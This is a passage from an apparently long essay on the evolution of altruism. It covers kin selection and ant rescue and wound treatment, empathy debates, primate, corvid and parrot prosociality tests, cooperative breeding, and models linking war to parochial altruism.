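| **Sister (average)** | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| **Brother** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Another worker's son (average)** | 0.375 | 0.15 |

Hamilton noticed in 1964 that a female ant, bee or wasp can be more closely related to her sisters than to her own young, which seemed to explain why eusociality had evolved so often in these haplodiploid insects. But a worker that raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers is related to them by an average of (3/4 + 1/4)/2 = 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Workers could do better by raising mostly sisters, but if every colony did so, males would become scarce and each would father more young, which would cancel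 the advantage. Termites are eusocial but not haplodiploid, and many haplodiploid wasps and bees live alone.

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma proposed that whether daughters evolve to stay and help depends on whether their mother mates for life with a single male. If she does, her daughters are as closely related to their siblings, on average, as to their own young, so a daughter should stay and help if she can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring. With ten fathers, her average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.275, and she would have to raise about 1.8 siblings for every offspring she gave up. In *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (2008), Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues reconstructed the mating habits of ancestral bees, wasps and ants, and found that the ancestral queens had mated with one male in all eight eusocial lineages they examined.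 Honeybee queens now mate with many males, but that habit evolved later, when workers could no longer leave and start families of their own.

Even within a colony of relatives, workers don't always give up reproduction willingly. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker is less closely related to another worker's son (0.15) than to the queen's son (0.25), so selection favours workers that destroy one another's eggs. Honeybee workers do eat most of these eggs, a behaviour called worker policing. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared ten species and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (Miler and Turza, 2021), a review of rescue by ants, describes the workers' sacrifice as partly coerced.

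### Ants that rescue their nestmates

Ants also take risks for one another without any known coercion. Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009), in *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, tied an ant by the waist to a piece of paper with nylon thread, partly buried it in sand and put five ants from one colony beside it for seven minutes. In all nine tests with an active nestmate, some of the five dug, carried sand away, bit the thread and pulled the victim's legs, but never its delicate antennae. The ants attempted no rescue in the other 45 tests, which used an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, a young cricket, a nestmate immobilised by cold, or an empty snare. They were aggressive towards the strangers and the cricket.

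Nowbahari and colleagues think active victims release a scent specific to their colony, but they doubt that a scent alone could direct bites to the thread. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* tested this further in red wood ants by putting two wire loops on each victim, a snare around its waist and an extra loop on its leg. The rescuers did not concentrate on the snare. They may bite any unusual object they find on a nestmate in trouble, without working out what is holding the nestmate.

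Rescuers also make mistakes. Miler and Turza describe experiments in which *Cataglyphis* workers often rescued newly emerged adults from other colonies and even other species, probably because such young ants do not yet carry a colony's scent. Help tends to go to victims that are still useful to the colony. In *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help*, Miler (2016) studied ants caught by antlions, larvae that trap prey in sand pits. Nestmates rescued victims less often, and gave up sooner, when carbon dioxide poisoning had shortened the victims' life expectancy. The poisoned ants may have signalled for help less. Either way, this is the opposite of what we would expect from kindness, which extends to those too weak to repay it.

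### Ants that treat wounds

The Matabele ant, *Megaponera analis*, hunts only termites, whose soldiers have powerful jaws. *Saving the injured* (Frank, Schmitt and colleagues, 2017) reports that raiding parties of several hundred ants carried home a median of three nestmates per raid. Some had lost a leg or antenna, and most had a termite clinging to them. When the researchers made 60 such ants walk home alone, 19 (32%) died, many of them caught by spiders. Only 2 of 20 healthy ants died on the same journey. Carried ants almost always survived, and 38 of 40 appeared on later raids. The researchers estimate that rescue lets a colony grow 28.7% larger than it otherwise could.

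Injured ants release two sulphur compounds from a gland at the jaws. When the researchers smeared the gland's contents on healthy ants, nestmates carried those home too. Nestmates also responded to frozen ants treated with a few billionths of a gram of the compounds. But the ants attacked injured ants from other colonies, and they ignored injured nestmates on the way out to a raid, when carrying them home would have meant leaving the column.

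Back in the nest, workers treat the wounds. Frank, Kesner and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*, infected leg wounds with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the iron-sharing bacterium. Within 36 hours, 93% of infected ants kept alone had died, compared with 8% of those returned to their nestmates. Workers licked the wounds and sometimes applied an antimicrobial secretion from a gland at the back of the thorax. They used it more on infected wounds than on clean ones, especially 10 to 12 hours after infection, when untreated ants begin to die. In a separate experiment, every infected ant died when the researchers plugged the glands of the whole group, compared with a third when the glands were open. Chemicals on an injured ant's surface change as an infection develops, which probably lets nestmates detect the infection.

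The carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus* has no such gland, but its workers amputate nestmates' injured legs. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society* (2024), Frank, Buffat and colleagues compared ants with infected wounds in the thigh and in the lower leg. Nestmates bit off the injured leg at its base in 21 of 24 ants with thigh wounds. All 21 survived, and the other three died. None of the 24 ants with lower-leg wounds lost the leg. Workers instead licked these wounds for longer, an average of 36 minutes in the first six hours compared with 18 minutes for thigh wounds.

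The ants could choose which legs to amputate by following a simple rule, "bite off legs with thigh wounds". They amputated about as often when the thigh wound was clean (76%) as when it was infected (88%), so they didn't need to diagnose anything. The rule makes medical sense. An amputation takes at least 40 minutes, and when the researchers amputated legs themselves, it saved ants with lower-leg infections only if they did it immediately. Thigh wounds allow more time, probably because they damage the muscles that pump the ant's blood and so slow the spread of bacteria. Colonies that followed the rule would keep more of their workers, even if no ant understood why it worked. A related African species also amputates whether or not the wound is infected, which more than doubles survival, according to the University of Würzburg's *Carpenter Ants* (2025).

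### Pupae that signal for their own destruction

In the garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, workers open the cocoons of pupae with deadly fungal infections, then bite and disinfect the pupae, killing them before the fungus can spread. *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies* found that workers recognise infected pupae by chemicals on their surface, but these chemicals could have been just a side effect of the disease.

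Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, kept infected and healthy pupae either alone or with two workers. They had fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon, so they could tell the pupae's own chemicals from those that had rubbed off the workers. Infected worker pupae made more of two chemicals, but only when workers were present. Their immune genes became more active with or without workers, so the chemicals weren't just a by-product of the immune response. When the researchers coated healthy pupae with extract from signalling pupae, workers opened more of them, though for worker pupae the difference was only just statistically significant.

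Infected queen pupae did not signal. They may have been putting their own future offspring ahead of the colony's safety, but they also had less need to signal, since the amount of fungus in them fell almost threefold after its peak while it kept rising in the worker pupae. A worker pupa loses little by signalling, because it would probably die anyway and would have had no offspring, and its relatives gain a good deal. Dawson and colleagues compare the worker pupae to infected cells in a body, which alert immune cells that then destroy them.

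This is an extreme case of biological altruism. But the signaller is an immobile insect in a cocoon, partway through rebuilding its body. Its signal is far more plausibly a chemical response to infection and the presence of workers than a decision to die for its sisters.

### Would an ant pass the rat's test?

Before the trapped-rat experiments, few people would have described ants rescuing each other as empathy. In *Pro-sociality without empathy* (2012), Marco Vasconcelos, Karen Hollis, Elise Nowbahari and Alex Kacelnik asked why the same behaviour should count as empathy in rats. Hollis and Nowbahari had worked on the *Cataglyphis* ant experiment.

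In both experiments, the animals freed a trapped companion by acting on the restraint itself, and mostly ignored an empty restraint. The ants were choosier about whom they helped. If selective, well-aimed rescue were enough to establish empathy, ants would have it too. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that this isn't enough. They ask for evidence that the helper represents the other's emotional state and acts with the goal of improving its wellbeing, and they think nobody has provided this for any animal but humans.

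They suggest borrowing two methods from research on learning. The first is goal devaluation. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may be pressing to get the food or out of habit. To find out, researchers feed it as much of that food as it will eat and then return it to the lever. If it immediately presses less, it was pressing for the food. To apply this to rescue, researchers could let a helper learn that its companion is now safer inside the tube than outside, perhaps because the arena smells of a predator. A helper that wanted its companion to be safe should leave the door shut.

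The second method tests whether a helper responds to the effects of its actions. Oxford University's *Rat and ant rescues 'don't show empathy'* gives the example of a trapped animal that becomes calmer when the helper moves away. A helper concerned about the trapped animal should then move away. To find out whether ants respond only to a distress signal, researchers could block a trapped ant's scent without freeing it and see whether its nestmates stop digging.

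The Matabele ants came close to failing a test of this kind when they carried healthy nestmates smeared with gland contents, since their help did no good. One such mistake isn't decisive, because a person may also rush to help an actor pretending to be hurt. A more informative test would give the same workers dozens of smeared nestmates that could obviously walk. If the workers kept carrying them, it would be hard to argue that they were trying to get injured ants home.

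The ants are a good reason not to infer empathy from rescue alone. The comparison has less force against the prairie vole experiments, in which observers' stress hormone levels tracked those of their companions. It also leaves out ancestry. Rats and humans inherited many of the same hormones and brain regions from a common ancestor, so similar behaviour is more likely to have a similar cause in a rat and a person than in an ant and a person. In *Nature's Glass Is Half Full*, Jonathan Balcombe similarly asks why anyone would judge rats' emotions by ants, and cites research on laughter and pessimism in rats. But evidence that rats have emotions doesn't establish that feelings about a companion lead a rat to open the door.

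### Do insects feel anything?

Balcombe was answering the science writer Matt Ridley. In *Rats rescuing rats looks like empathy, but what about ants?*, Ridley calls it "absurd" to think that ants are capable of empathic suffering, and argues that the rat experiments therefore prove nothing about motives. His argument depends on knowing that ants have no relevant inner life, but he offers no evidence for that, and research on bees has made it less obvious.

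In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) taught honeybees to associate one mixture of two odours with sugar and another with bitter quinine. They then shook some of the bees, as a badger raiding the hive might. The shaken bees were more likely to refuse in-between mixtures, as if they expected the worst, which anxious people also tend to do. Perry, Baciadonna and Chittka (2016) found roughly the reverse in bumblebees. After an unexpected drop of sugar solution, bees flew sooner to a colour halfway between one they associated with sugar and one they didn't, and a drug that blocks dopamine removed the effect. Researchers call such states "emotion-like" because they have some of the functions of emotions, but nobody knows whether bees feel them.

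If bees do have feelings, a shaken bee is pessimistic about its own prospects, and a bee given sugar is optimistic about its own next meal. An animal can have rich feelings about what happens to itself and none about what happens to others, as seems to be true of many solitary animals. Romero-González and colleagues (2025) reported in *Positive affective contagion in bumble bees* that bees became more willing to try an ambiguous colour after spending time with a bee in a positive state, but this is only emotional contagion. To show concern, a bee would also have to act to improve another bee's state, and change what it did when a different action would help more.

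Rescue in ants can therefore be explained without caring. The frozen dummies, the smeared nestmates and the rescued strangers all fit that explanation better, though the evidence doesn't rule out caring. Frank and colleagues suggest that rescue evolved separately in different groups of animals, with different triggers, such as chemical signals in insects and empathy in humans and possibly other mammals.

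### Convergence without kindness

Among ants alone, selection has repeatedly produced species that rescue their nestmates, for example by digging them out. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* counts 25 species known to rescue, and says that the behaviour evolved independently where the risk of entrapment or injury is high. Different signals trigger it. Miler and Turza report that buried leaf-cutter ants attract help by rubbing parts of their bodies together to make a sound, while in a species of fire ant the main trigger is the carbon dioxide that trapped ants give off.

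Amoebas, bacteria, termites and ants separately evolved to help others in ways that reduced their own survival or reproduction, because under their conditions helping spread copies of the helper's genes, whatever prompted the help. These separate origins are good evidence that helping evolves easily, but no evidence that caring does.

A supporter of the repeated-interaction hypothesis could fairly object that ants don't deal with one another as individuals. Most seem to recognise a nestmate by the colony's scent, so an ant may spend its life among the same companions without having a relationship with any of them. But ants are also a problem for the specific-pressures hypothesis. They have close kinship, shared care of the young and complete dependence on one another, often to a greater degree than any mammal, yet they show no good sign of kindness. So these pressures can't be sufficient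 for kindness, though they may be necessary. The kind of animal they act on must also matter, and perhaps whether its young need a carer that responds to them as individuals.

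## Which ways of life go with generosity?

Monkeys, apes, crows and parrots are a better test of the two hypotheses than ants. Many of them know their companions individually and live in lasting groups, but they differ in how they raise their young and how much they need each other. If repeated interaction were enough to make animals generous, those differences should have little effect on how generous they are.

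For a long time researchers couldn't compare species fairly, because they tested each one differently and small changes to the apparatus could change the result. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, avoided this problem by giving the same test to 24 groups of primates from 15 species, including humans.

### The group service test

In this test an animal can feed the others in its group but not itself. A board with a food bowl and a handle sits on sloping rails outside the cage. The board slides out of reach unless an animal pulls the handle and holds on.

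At first the board stays still against the mesh while the animals get used to taking food from it. To measure how well the animals tolerate each other around food, the researchers then put out 35 treats, one at a time, on each of two days and record how evenly the group divides them. Next they release the board and train each animal to pull the handle with one hand and take food with the other. An animal passes once it has done this seven times, which shows that it knows what the handle does.

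For the test, the researchers move the bowl more than two arms' lengths from the handle. An animal pulling the handle can't reach the food, and if it lets go, the board slides away. The group gets food only if one animal leaves the place nearest the bowl, goes to the handle and holds it until another has taken the food. Each group gets 70 such chances in each of five sessions. After every five trials, they put food near the handle, where the puller can take it, to check that the animals are still interested.

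Two controls help rule out other reasons for pulling. In alternate sessions the bowl is empty, and the experimenter calls "look here!" as usual but touches the bowl with a stick. Animals that just enjoy playing with the board should pull in these sessions too. Later, in groups that have kept giving, a fine grid covers the food so that the animals can see and smell it but can't get it. An animal that can't resist pulling when it sees food should keep pulling, while one that pulls to feed its companions should gradually stop.

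A group's score is the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which a companion got the food. By then the animals have had plenty of time to learn that pulling brings them nothing. The score counts only deliveries by animals that pulled significantly more often in the test than in the control sessions. Pulling a handle takes little effort, so a high score is evidence of prosocial behaviour but only weak evidence of how much an animal would give up.

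### Three explanations

Researchers have used the test mainly to choose between three explanations of why some species are more generous than others. According to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, animals that help to raise other parents' young must look for chances to feed and carry them without waiting to be asked, and this makes them readier to give in general. If so, generosity should increase with the amount of allomaternal care (care by anyone other than the mother, including the father).

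According to the self-domestication hypothesis, selection against aggression makes animals more tolerant of each other at close quarters, and generosity appears as a by-product. The most tolerant species should therefore be the most generous. Bonobos are the usual example among apes. Among birds, the best candidates are species that nest in colonies, because they have to tolerate close neighbours.

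The interdependence hypothesis is broader. It predicts that animals will be generous to those they need, according to their stake in the other's survival. Animals may need each other to raise young, but also as allies in fights. Even members of an aggressive species could therefore be generous, but only towards the partners they depend on.

The explanations overlap, since helpers at a nest must both tolerate and need one another. It takes unusual species to separate them.

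### Monkeys, apes and children

Among primates, allomaternal care (care of the young by animals other than the mother) predicted generosity far better than anything else Burkart and colleagues tried. They compared the predictors using a score that rises as a statistical model fits worse, and a gap of 10 points usually counts as decisive. The next best predictor, whether the species forms lasting pairs, scored 16 points worse than allomaternal care. Tolerance around food scored 18 points worse, brain size 20 and cooperative hunting 24. Species with larger brains gave slightly less.

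Marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys in which fathers and older offspring carry and feed the infants, often gave food to others. In one group of lion tamarins, food reached a companion in 98.6% of trials in the last session. The figure was 12% for a group of chimpanzees over the last two sessions, and zero for Japanese and lion-tailed macaques. Three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich, aged four to seven, gave about as much as the pattern in the other primates predicted, given how much humans share infant care.

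All of these species live in groups, so group living can't explain the differences. Strong friendships don't explain them either. Male chimpanzees form close bonds with other males but didn't favour them in the test, and breeding pairs of marmosets fed each other less often than expected by chance.

The 15-species sample is weaker than its size suggests, because 11 of the species had only one group each. Apart from humans, all the cooperative breeders belonged to a single family, the callitrichids, which includes marmosets and tamarins. The callitrichids may have inherited their generosity from one ancestor, which would leave only two independent cases, them and humans. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie* (Horn, Scheer and colleagues, 2016) pointed this out and studied birds instead, in which cooperative breeding is much more common.

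### Crows and parrots

For birds, a perch on a seesaw replaces the handle. A bird that lands on the perch tips food within reach of the others, and has to stay there until one of them takes the food. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues, 2020) tested 72 birds from eight species of corvid, the crow family. *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (Brucks, Dam and colleagues, 2025) tested one group from each of four parrot species. The table gives the scores, with two figures for species with two groups.

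| | Cooperative breeder? | Nests in | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corvids** | | | |
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Colonies | 98%, 64% |
| Carrion crow | Sometimes | Territories | 57% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | Colonies | 33% |
| Rook | No | Colonies | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | Territories | 70%, 0% |
| Common raven | No | Territories | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | Territories | 16% |
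| Siberian jay | No | Territories | 0%, 0% |
| **Parrots** | | | |
| Eclectus parrot | Yes | Territories | 98% |
| Blue-headed macaw | No | Probably territories | 94% |
| Galah | No | Colonies | 78% |
| African grey parrot | No | Territories | 25% |

The two corvids that breed cooperatively gave a lot, as the cooperative breeding hypothesis predicts, but the pattern differed by sex. Females landed on the perch more often in species that breed cooperatively, and males did so more often in species that nest in colonies. The result for males held whichever species the researchers left out of the analysis, but the result for females held in only two of eight such checks, so the evidence linking cooperative breeding to generosity in corvids is fairly weak. Horn and colleagues suggest that females, which usually do all the incubating, may use food to keep helpers in the group, and that males in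 crowded colonies may give food to advertise their quality. They call these results preliminary.

Individual birds also had a large effect on the scores. The New Caledonian crow group that scored 70% had three birds, and a juvenile made 95% of the deliveries. The group that scored zero had only two birds. Only three of the 12 rooks got used to the apparatus, so there were few birds to give or receive food. In the second group of magpies, food reached a companion in 96% of trials, but one bird landed almost as often when a net blocked the food (16 times) as when others could get it (17 times), so she evidently wasn't landing to feed anyone. Without her deliveries, the figure falls to 64%.

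The parrot results are harder still to interpret. Wild eclectus males work together to feed several nesting females, and the captive ones gave more than any other parrot. But the blue-headed macaws, which don't breed cooperatively, gave nearly as much, and the difference between cooperative breeders and the rest was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The colonial galahs landed less often than the territorial species, the opposite of the corvid result. Galahs were the only colonial parrots tested, and there was only one group of them, so nobody can tell whether nesting habits affected the result.

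The African greys delivered food in 85% and 93% of trials in their first two sessions, but in only 25% over the last two. When the researchers repeated the test some weeks later, the parrots delivered food in 82.5% of trials. In an earlier experiment, where parrots could pass a neighbour tokens to exchange for food, the species ranked in the opposite order, with African greys helping and blue-headed macaws not helping.

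Two eclectus parrots and two galahs had also learned to use the test for their own benefit. They landed on the perch repeatedly because this ended a control trial early and brought forward the next trial in which they could feed themselves. Without those two eclectus parrots, the species' success over all five sessions drops from 99% to 49%, although that leaves only three birds. Brucks and colleagues add that captive parrots may work an apparatus because they have little else to do.

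### Generosity in a despotic society

Japanese macaques live in strict hierarchies, fight often and don't breed cooperatively. Both the cooperative breeding and the self-domestication hypotheses predict that they should give little, and the captive group that Burkart and colleagues tested scored zero. But when Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues repeated the test for *Prosociality in a despotic society* (2023), a group of about 170 that roam a large wooded enclosure in Austria scored 68.8%, close to the score of some cooperative breeders.

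The figure needs some caution because only 25 macaques took part, all of them volunteers, and nine made the deliveries that counted. Most of those nine had pressed the handle significantly more in the test than in one of the two kinds of control session, but not the other. Only three macaques pressed significantly more in the test than in both. Still, the 25 together pressed in 88% of test trials, compared with 36% of trials with no food and 35% of trials with blocked food, so many of them seem to have cared whether anyone got the peanuts. On average, each of the nine gave away 19 pieces and received about four.

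The macaques were choosy about who benefited. On average, each giver gave a relative 3.7 pieces of food and a non-relative 0.3. They were also more likely to feed companions that would eat beside them peacefully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that a macaque's rank depends on its allies, so it benefits from being generous to a few of them. Kinship alone could explain much of this pattern, but not the food given to non-relatives.

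*Despotism promotes dyadic cooperation through enhanced interdependencies in non-human primate societies* (Bhattacharjee, Zijlstra and colleagues, 2026) followed this up in six species of macaque, from very despotic to fairly egalitarian. Two monkeys had to pull the two ends of a string at the same moment to bring in food for both. Monkeys in more despotic societies succeeded more often, but with fewer partners. In the most despotic species, only 32% of possible pairs ever cooperated, compared with 89% in the most egalitarian. In computer simulations of grooming, steep hierarchies produced fewer but more stable bonds, which may explain this pattern. Because both monkeys got food, the experiment tested teamwork rather than generosity.

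A more general difficulty with the interdependence hypothesis is that researchers can nearly always find some way in which generous animals depend on each other. Brucks and colleagues explain the blue-headed macaws' generosity by their dependence on partners and small groups, but little is known about how these birds live in the wild. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers need to know how much the animals depend on each other before they measure generosity.

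*Higher social tolerance in wild versus captive common marmosets* (De Oliveira Terceiro, Arruda and colleagues, 2021) compared marmosets in the two settings. Captivity reduces competition, because keepers provide plenty of food. It also reduces the animals' dependence on each other, because there are no predators to watch for and nobody has to carry infants far. Lemurs, orangutans and chimpanzees are more tolerant of each other in captivity, so in those species the reduced competition seems to matter more. But when the researchers put out banana for the marmosets, the wild ones ate side by side and shared food more than the captive ones did. The study included only two wild groups. Familiarity is a poor explanation for the difference, since captive marmosets can hardly get away from each other.

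This, together with the range of scores from 0 to 98% among animals that all live in groups, is evidence that dealing with the same companions every day is not enough to make an animal generous. Generosity may depend instead on needing those companions to raise young, find food or win fights.

### Are chimpanzees indifferent?

Chimpanzees' low score in the group service test came midway through a long debate about their generosity. In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005) gave 18 adults a choice between two options that brought them the same food, one of which also fed a chimpanzee they knew. The choosers took the generous option no more often when another chimpanzee was there to benefit than when none was, even though they had nothing to lose by it.

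Two years later, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) reported almost the opposite from a sanctuary in Uganda, in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*. When chimpanzees saw a person they barely knew reaching in vain for a stick, they often handed it over whether or not they got a reward, much as 18-month-old children did. They still helped when it took more effort. In a third experiment, they used a skill they had just learned to let an unrelated chimpanzee reach food.

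The tests differ in what they require the animal to notice. In a choice test, a chimpanzee has its own food to think about, and nobody is visibly struggling. It may also be drawn to whichever side holds more food. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees slightly preferred the generous option, but not once the researchers had controlled for the amount of food on each side. The absence of a preference is good evidence of indifference only if the same test can detect concern where we would expect it, such as between a mother and her young.

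A later experiment did test mothers and their offspring. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees*, six chimpanzees chose whether to feed both themselves and a partner, only themselves or only the partner. They fed both in 79% of choices. But when they could feed only one, they preferred to feed themselves.

Chimpanzees are also more likely to help when asked. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put pairs of chimpanzees in neighbouring booths, each with the tool that the other needed. The chimpanzees passed tools across when their partner asked. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes another experiment, in which chimpanzees could remove a peg to send a reward to a companion. They did so more often when the companion was there and asking for more.

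Some researchers doubt that chimpanzees help each other. The University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism* describes two experiments, reported in 2016, in which chimpanzees could control whether a companion got food and showed no preference either way. The researchers argued that earlier signs of helping could be by-products of the test methods. In *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018) replied that it was unclear whether the chimpanzees had understood the apparatus, and that earlier experiments had already dealt with the alternative explanations.

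The chimpanzees' 12% is therefore evidence that they seldom volunteer food, and much weaker evidence that they don't care about each other. Most people don't feed their colleagues unasked either, but will pass the salt when someone asks for it. Responding to a visible need may be closer to kindness than unprompted giving, although an animal can also give in to begging just to make it stop. Chimpanzee groups also differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which a chimpanzee could press a button to release juice for the others, and the more tolerant of three groups pressed it more.

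### The generous bonobo

Bonobos have a reputation for being peaceful, and supporters of the self-domestication hypothesis expect them to be more generous than chimpanzees. In *Bonobos Share with Strangers* (2013), a bonobo in a room full of food could eat alone or open a door to let in either a groupmate or a stranger. Bonobos shared with strangers at least as readily as with groupmates, according to the review *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*. However, they may have let strangers in partly for the company.

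Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, gave a group of 13 bonobos at a Belgian zoo a choice test and the group service test. In the choice test, the bonobos picked the generous option about equally often when a companion could take the food (53%) and when a clear panel blocked access to it (49%). In the group service test, they delivered food in 8 of 350 trials. Three youngsters made all eight deliveries, although seven adults had learned to use the apparatus.

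Verspeek and colleagues point out that most experiments showing generous bonobos had used young ones. They also suggest that adults may dislike seeing a companion get food when they get none. The study covered only one group, and a score of 2% doesn't rule out other kinds of help, but the result is some evidence against the view that a peaceful temperament makes animals generous. *Critical issues* also mentions a study of captive apes in which chimpanzees shared more food than bonobos did.

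### Is shared care really the cause?

Several cooperative breeders have failed tests of generosity. Verspeek and colleagues list negative results for cotton-top tamarins, meerkats, carrion crows and azure-winged magpies. The tamarins, crows and magpies all gave food in the group service test, so the type of test probably matters for them. Carrion crows, for example, didn't pass tokens to a companion that could exchange them for food, but Horn and colleagues (2020) think the crows may not have grasped what the tokens were worth. Meerkats have no such positive result, so they remain evidence against the hypothesis.

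Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe made a more basic criticism in 2015, that feeding others' young doesn't require a new, general wish to give. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2016) explains that parents already have hormones and responses to begging that lead them to feed their young, and helpers could use the same ones. In the wild, callitrichids give food almost entirely to the young. Most of this is "tolerated theft" after begging, and the owner often resists. When food passes between wild adults, the dominant female has usually stolen it. So the group service test measures a behaviour that these monkeys rarely show in the wild.

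Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik replied that about 10% of food donations among captive marmosets pass between adults, but Thornton and colleagues couldn't find that figure in the conference abstract cited for it. De Oliveira Terceiro and colleagues cite better support, a comparison of callitrichid species which found that adults shared more food with each other in species where mothers depended more on help with their infants. If Thornton and colleagues are right about the mechanism, a response that evolved for hungry infants might spread to hungry adults, which may explain how generosity could first arise. It would also explain why adults seldom show it outside experiments that supply a handle and a bowl of treats.

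Another objection was that the blocked control came after the main test, so the animals might have stopped pulling out of boredom. Horn and colleagues (2016) repeated the main test with their magpies months later. The two groups landed in 92% and 98% of trials with food and 12% and 20% of trials without it, so boredom is not a good explanation.

Thornton and colleagues, citing Joan Silk and Bailey House (2016) among others, also object to treating cooperative breeders as one peaceful type. These species differ widely in group size, how many members breed and how much they fight over breeding. Female marmosets, for example, sometimes compete fiercely for the breeding position. Helpers may also have less generous motives. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, some groups punish members that don't help, so a helper may be working to be allowed to stay.

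### Where cooperative breeding comes from

If shared care does make animals more generous, we also need to know what leads to shared care. One factor is low promiscuity. As with worker insects, a young bird that stays to help its parents is more closely related to the chicks it raises if its mother mates with only one male. In 2010, Charlie Cornwallis and colleagues compared 267 bird species and found that cooperative breeders were less promiscuous than other species, as we would expect if closer relatedness favors helping.

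Cooperative breeding is also linked to climate. Cooperatively breeding birds, such as the superb starlings of Kenya, tend to live where it is hot and rain is unpredictable, and Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock reported in 2017 that cooperatively breeding mammals tend to live in dry places. That same year, Cornwallis and colleagues reconstructed the order of events across more than 4,000 bird species and found that cooperative breeding had usually evolved before the move into harsh environments. Birds that already had helpers were better able to make that move. Hardship may therefore affect where cooperative species survive more than whether species become cooperative.

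Something similar may have happened in our own ancestors. Human mothers get an unusual amount of help for an ape. After early infancy, others provide about half of the childcare. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue that this help began early and made our large, helpless babies and slow-growing brains possible. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* reports that cooperative breeding increased in a computer model when conditions were harsh. It also describes the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. The amount of meat a hunter brought home over 90 days could vary greatly with illness, injury and luck, and a couple couldn't reliably feed their children without food from other families.

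A harsh environment doesn't necessarily make animals need each other, though. Siberian jays live in family groups through severe winters, but each survives on food that it has hidden, mostly for itself. An animal with its own store of food has less reason to care whether its neighbours eat. This may explain why the jays were the least generous corvids in the group service test, where they delivered nothing. But they were also the only corvids that Horn and colleagues tested in the wild, so they may just have been distracted.

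## Does care for the group come with hostility to outsiders?

Animals that depend on their group often compete with neighbouring groups of their own species for food and land. When groups fight over territory, each member that joins in risks injury for land that the whole group will share, including those that stayed out of danger. Biologists call self-sacrifice for one's own group combined with hostility to other groups "parochial altruism". Darwin suspected that war had made people more loyal to their fellows. If so, kindness may have evolved together with cruelty, and animals that care about their companions may tend to be dangerous to outsiders.

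### How war could favour altruism

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models Darwin's idea by simulating 20 groups of early humans, each with 26 members of the same generation. Every member has or lacks each of two inherited traits, altruism and parochialism.

An altruist gives up 0.01 units of payoff to produce 0.02 units, which the whole group shares equally. It gets back less than 0.001 of this itself, so it would do better by giving nothing. A parochial member is hostile to other groups and misses out on peaceful dealings with them. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026 in all. The traits combine into four types:

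| | Altruist | Not an altruist |
|---|---|---|
| **Parochial** | Helps its group and fights for it | Shuns outsiders but won't fight |
| **Tolerant** | Helps its group and deals with outsiders | Deals with outsiders but helps nobody |

Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. There are no wars without parochial members, so altruists only make sacrifices for benefits that others share. Parochial members who aren't altruists miss the gains from peaceful dealings with outsiders and get nothing for their hostility, because none of them will risk death for the group.

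War changes this when both traits are present. Suppose parochial altruists, who are the only fighters, make up 60% of one group and 30% of another. The difference of 0.3 gives a hostile meeting a 30% chance of turning into a war. In a war, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, the other side also loses 75% of its survivors (2.5 × 0.3), and the winners' offspring replace them. Otherwise, the war is a draw and only fighters die.

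A fighter would still leave more offspring on average if it were selfish or tolerant, even though its side would then be slightly more likely to lose. But evenly matched groups avoid war, so groups with many parochial altruists mostly fight groups with few. Most of the people who die in a defeat therefore belong to the other three types, and many of their replacements are children of parochial altruists.

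The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, only 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile, but most people gave nothing to their own group. In the warlike one, two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

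These results depend on how often people die in war and how often they change groups. In the warlike condition, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans that is more than three times as high, though researchers dispute such estimates. A quarter of each generation moved to another group at random. More movement or larger groups would make the groups more alike, leading to fewer wars and fewer parochial altruists. Heavier losses among the defeated have the opposite effect.

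### Doubts about the model

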